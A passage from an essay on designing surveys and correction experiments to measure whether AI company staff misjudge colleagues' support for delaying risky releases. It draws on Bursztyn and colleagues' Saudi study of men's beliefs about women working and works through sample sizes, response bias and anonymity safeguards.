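If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 150 guesses has a standard error of 20/√150, or 1.6 points. Combining this with the 4-point standard error of the figure being guessed gives √(4² + 1.6²), or about 4.3 points. An observed miss of 10 points would then be about 2.3 standard errors, which would usually count as statistically significant. But if the average guess were really off by 10 points, the study would detect it only about 64% of the time, because chance can make the observed miss smaller. To detect it 90% of the time, the study would need nearly 300 people per company.

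False consensus would be easier to detect. With 90 supporters and 60 opponents, the standard error of the gap between their average guesses is about 3.3 points, so a 20-point gap like the one in the invented company of 100 researchers would be about six standard errors.

The predictions about conduct are harder to test. If staff give an average chance of 80% to ten events and six of them happen, the staff look too trusting. But if their forecasts were calibrated, eight events would happen on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so six is not very surprising. More respondents wouldn't help, because they would all be predicting the same ten events. If 24 of 40 unrelated events happened instead, the evidence that staff were too trusting would be strong. Finding 40 is difficult in a year with a handful of major releases, so the researchers would probably have to follow the companies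 for longer.

### Getting honest answers from inside a company

Who answers a survey could matter more than how many people do. If supporters of a delay were twice as likely to respond as opponents, a measured 60% would correspond to only 43% of the staff. That 17-point difference is larger than the error the study is meant to detect. Inviting 200 randomly chosen employees and persuading 150 to answer would be better than emailing 1,500 and getting 150 answers. If 60% of those 150 supported a delay, true support with 200 invited would be between 45% and 70%, however the other 50 would have answered (ignoring ordinary sampling error). With 1,500 invited, it could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

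To reach a response rate of 75%, the researchers would need companies to provide a staff list to sample from and let people answer during working hours. Companies have good reasons to refuse. A finding that most engineers wanted a delay they didn't get could embarrass a company after an accident. Lawyers might also dislike questions about joint delays with competitors, given the argument between Amodei and Altman over antitrust law. An outside group could reduce the risk of embarrassment by publishing only combined results and giving each company its own figures privately, but the public would then not know which company was more committed.

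If the companies refused, researchers could still contact staff directly. The July 2026 letter showed that organisers could reach more than a thousand of them within a day. But those who answered would be volunteers, and the researchers couldn't easily tell how they differed from staff who didn't answer.

The Saudi study offers a practical way to protect respondents while following them over time. The survey company held a list of names and phone numbers but never saw the answers. Bursztyn and colleagues saw the answers but not the names, and used the last three digits of each man's phone number to match his answers to a later phone call. Twelve pairs of men in the same sessions shared the same three digits, so the researchers had to leave them out of the follow-up. Among 150 people at a single company, chance would produce about 11 such pairs, so a survey there should use longer codes. Those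 running it would also have to avoid publishing results for very small teams, where everyone could guess who had said what.

### What happens when people learn the truth

In a correction experiment, researchers tell some people what others really think and see whether they then act differently. This can show whether a mistaken belief has been keeping people from acting, which a survey alone can't.

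Bursztyn and colleagues did this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew about half of the others in his group. 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many in their group agreed. The researchers showed a random half the true figure. Every man could then choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

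Of the men who got no information, 23% chose the job service, and the share was 9 points higher among those who saw the true figure. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated support, whose rate started at 21% and rose by more than half. The information made no difference to the other men, as one would expect if it worked by correcting beliefs about others.

Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men. The share who said their wives had interviewed for one was 6%, compared with 1%. The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found work. The results also relied on the husbands' own reports, and about a quarter of the original sample was missing from the follow-up. In a separate experiment, a survey company recorded women's behavior directly. It told some of about 300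 female job-seekers how many Saudi men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose a better-paid job outside the home from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for it from 15% to 26%.

The correction might not work for related beliefs. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found very different patterns on questions about how that work affects the family. Similarly, engineers might underestimate support for longer testing and overestimate support for letting outsiders inspect their models. Researchers would have to correct the specific belief that matters for the decision they want to study.

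At an AI company, the decision could be whether engineers sign their names to a request for more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 9 points in Riyadh, researchers would need about 380 people in each group. They would also have to stop the informed engineers from telling the others, perhaps by choosing at random which whole teams to inform. The effect could easily be smaller. Geiger and colleagues told people how many others in their country accepted that humans contribute to climate change, and this had little or no effect on participants' willingness to speak up. The Saudi men had also learned about people they knew, just before making a private choice that cost them $5, while an engineer who publicly opposes a launch risks much more.

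Better measurement could also do harm if companies are careful only because they overestimate each other's commitment. In the assurance game described earlier, each company should be careful only if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is above 2/3. Suppose two companies each put that chance at 80%, so both are careful and each gets 4. Then a survey finds that only half the staff at each would support a delay. If both companies lower their estimates to 50%, both will rush and each will get 2.

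The Saudi experiment provides little evidence about this danger. Some of the men who hadn't underestimated support must have overestimated it, and their behaviour didn't change when they learned the truth. But with 87% in favour, nobody could have overestimated support by much.

Researchers could reduce the risk of discouraging a joint delay by publishing both the share of staff who would accept a delay while rivals carry on and the share who would accept one that rivals joined. If these were 50% and 85%, a company that saw only the first figure would be too pessimistic about a joint delay. Before they see the results, researchers should also commit to publishing them, because staff would soon stop believing corrections that were always encouraging.

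Discouraging news can make some people more careful. An engineer who relied on her colleagues to object to a risky release may object herself once she learns that few of them would. The founder in the earlier example skipped a precaution because she thought a regulator was 70% likely to step in. If she learned that the chance was really 30%, she would take the precaution, provided that she bears most of the harm herself.
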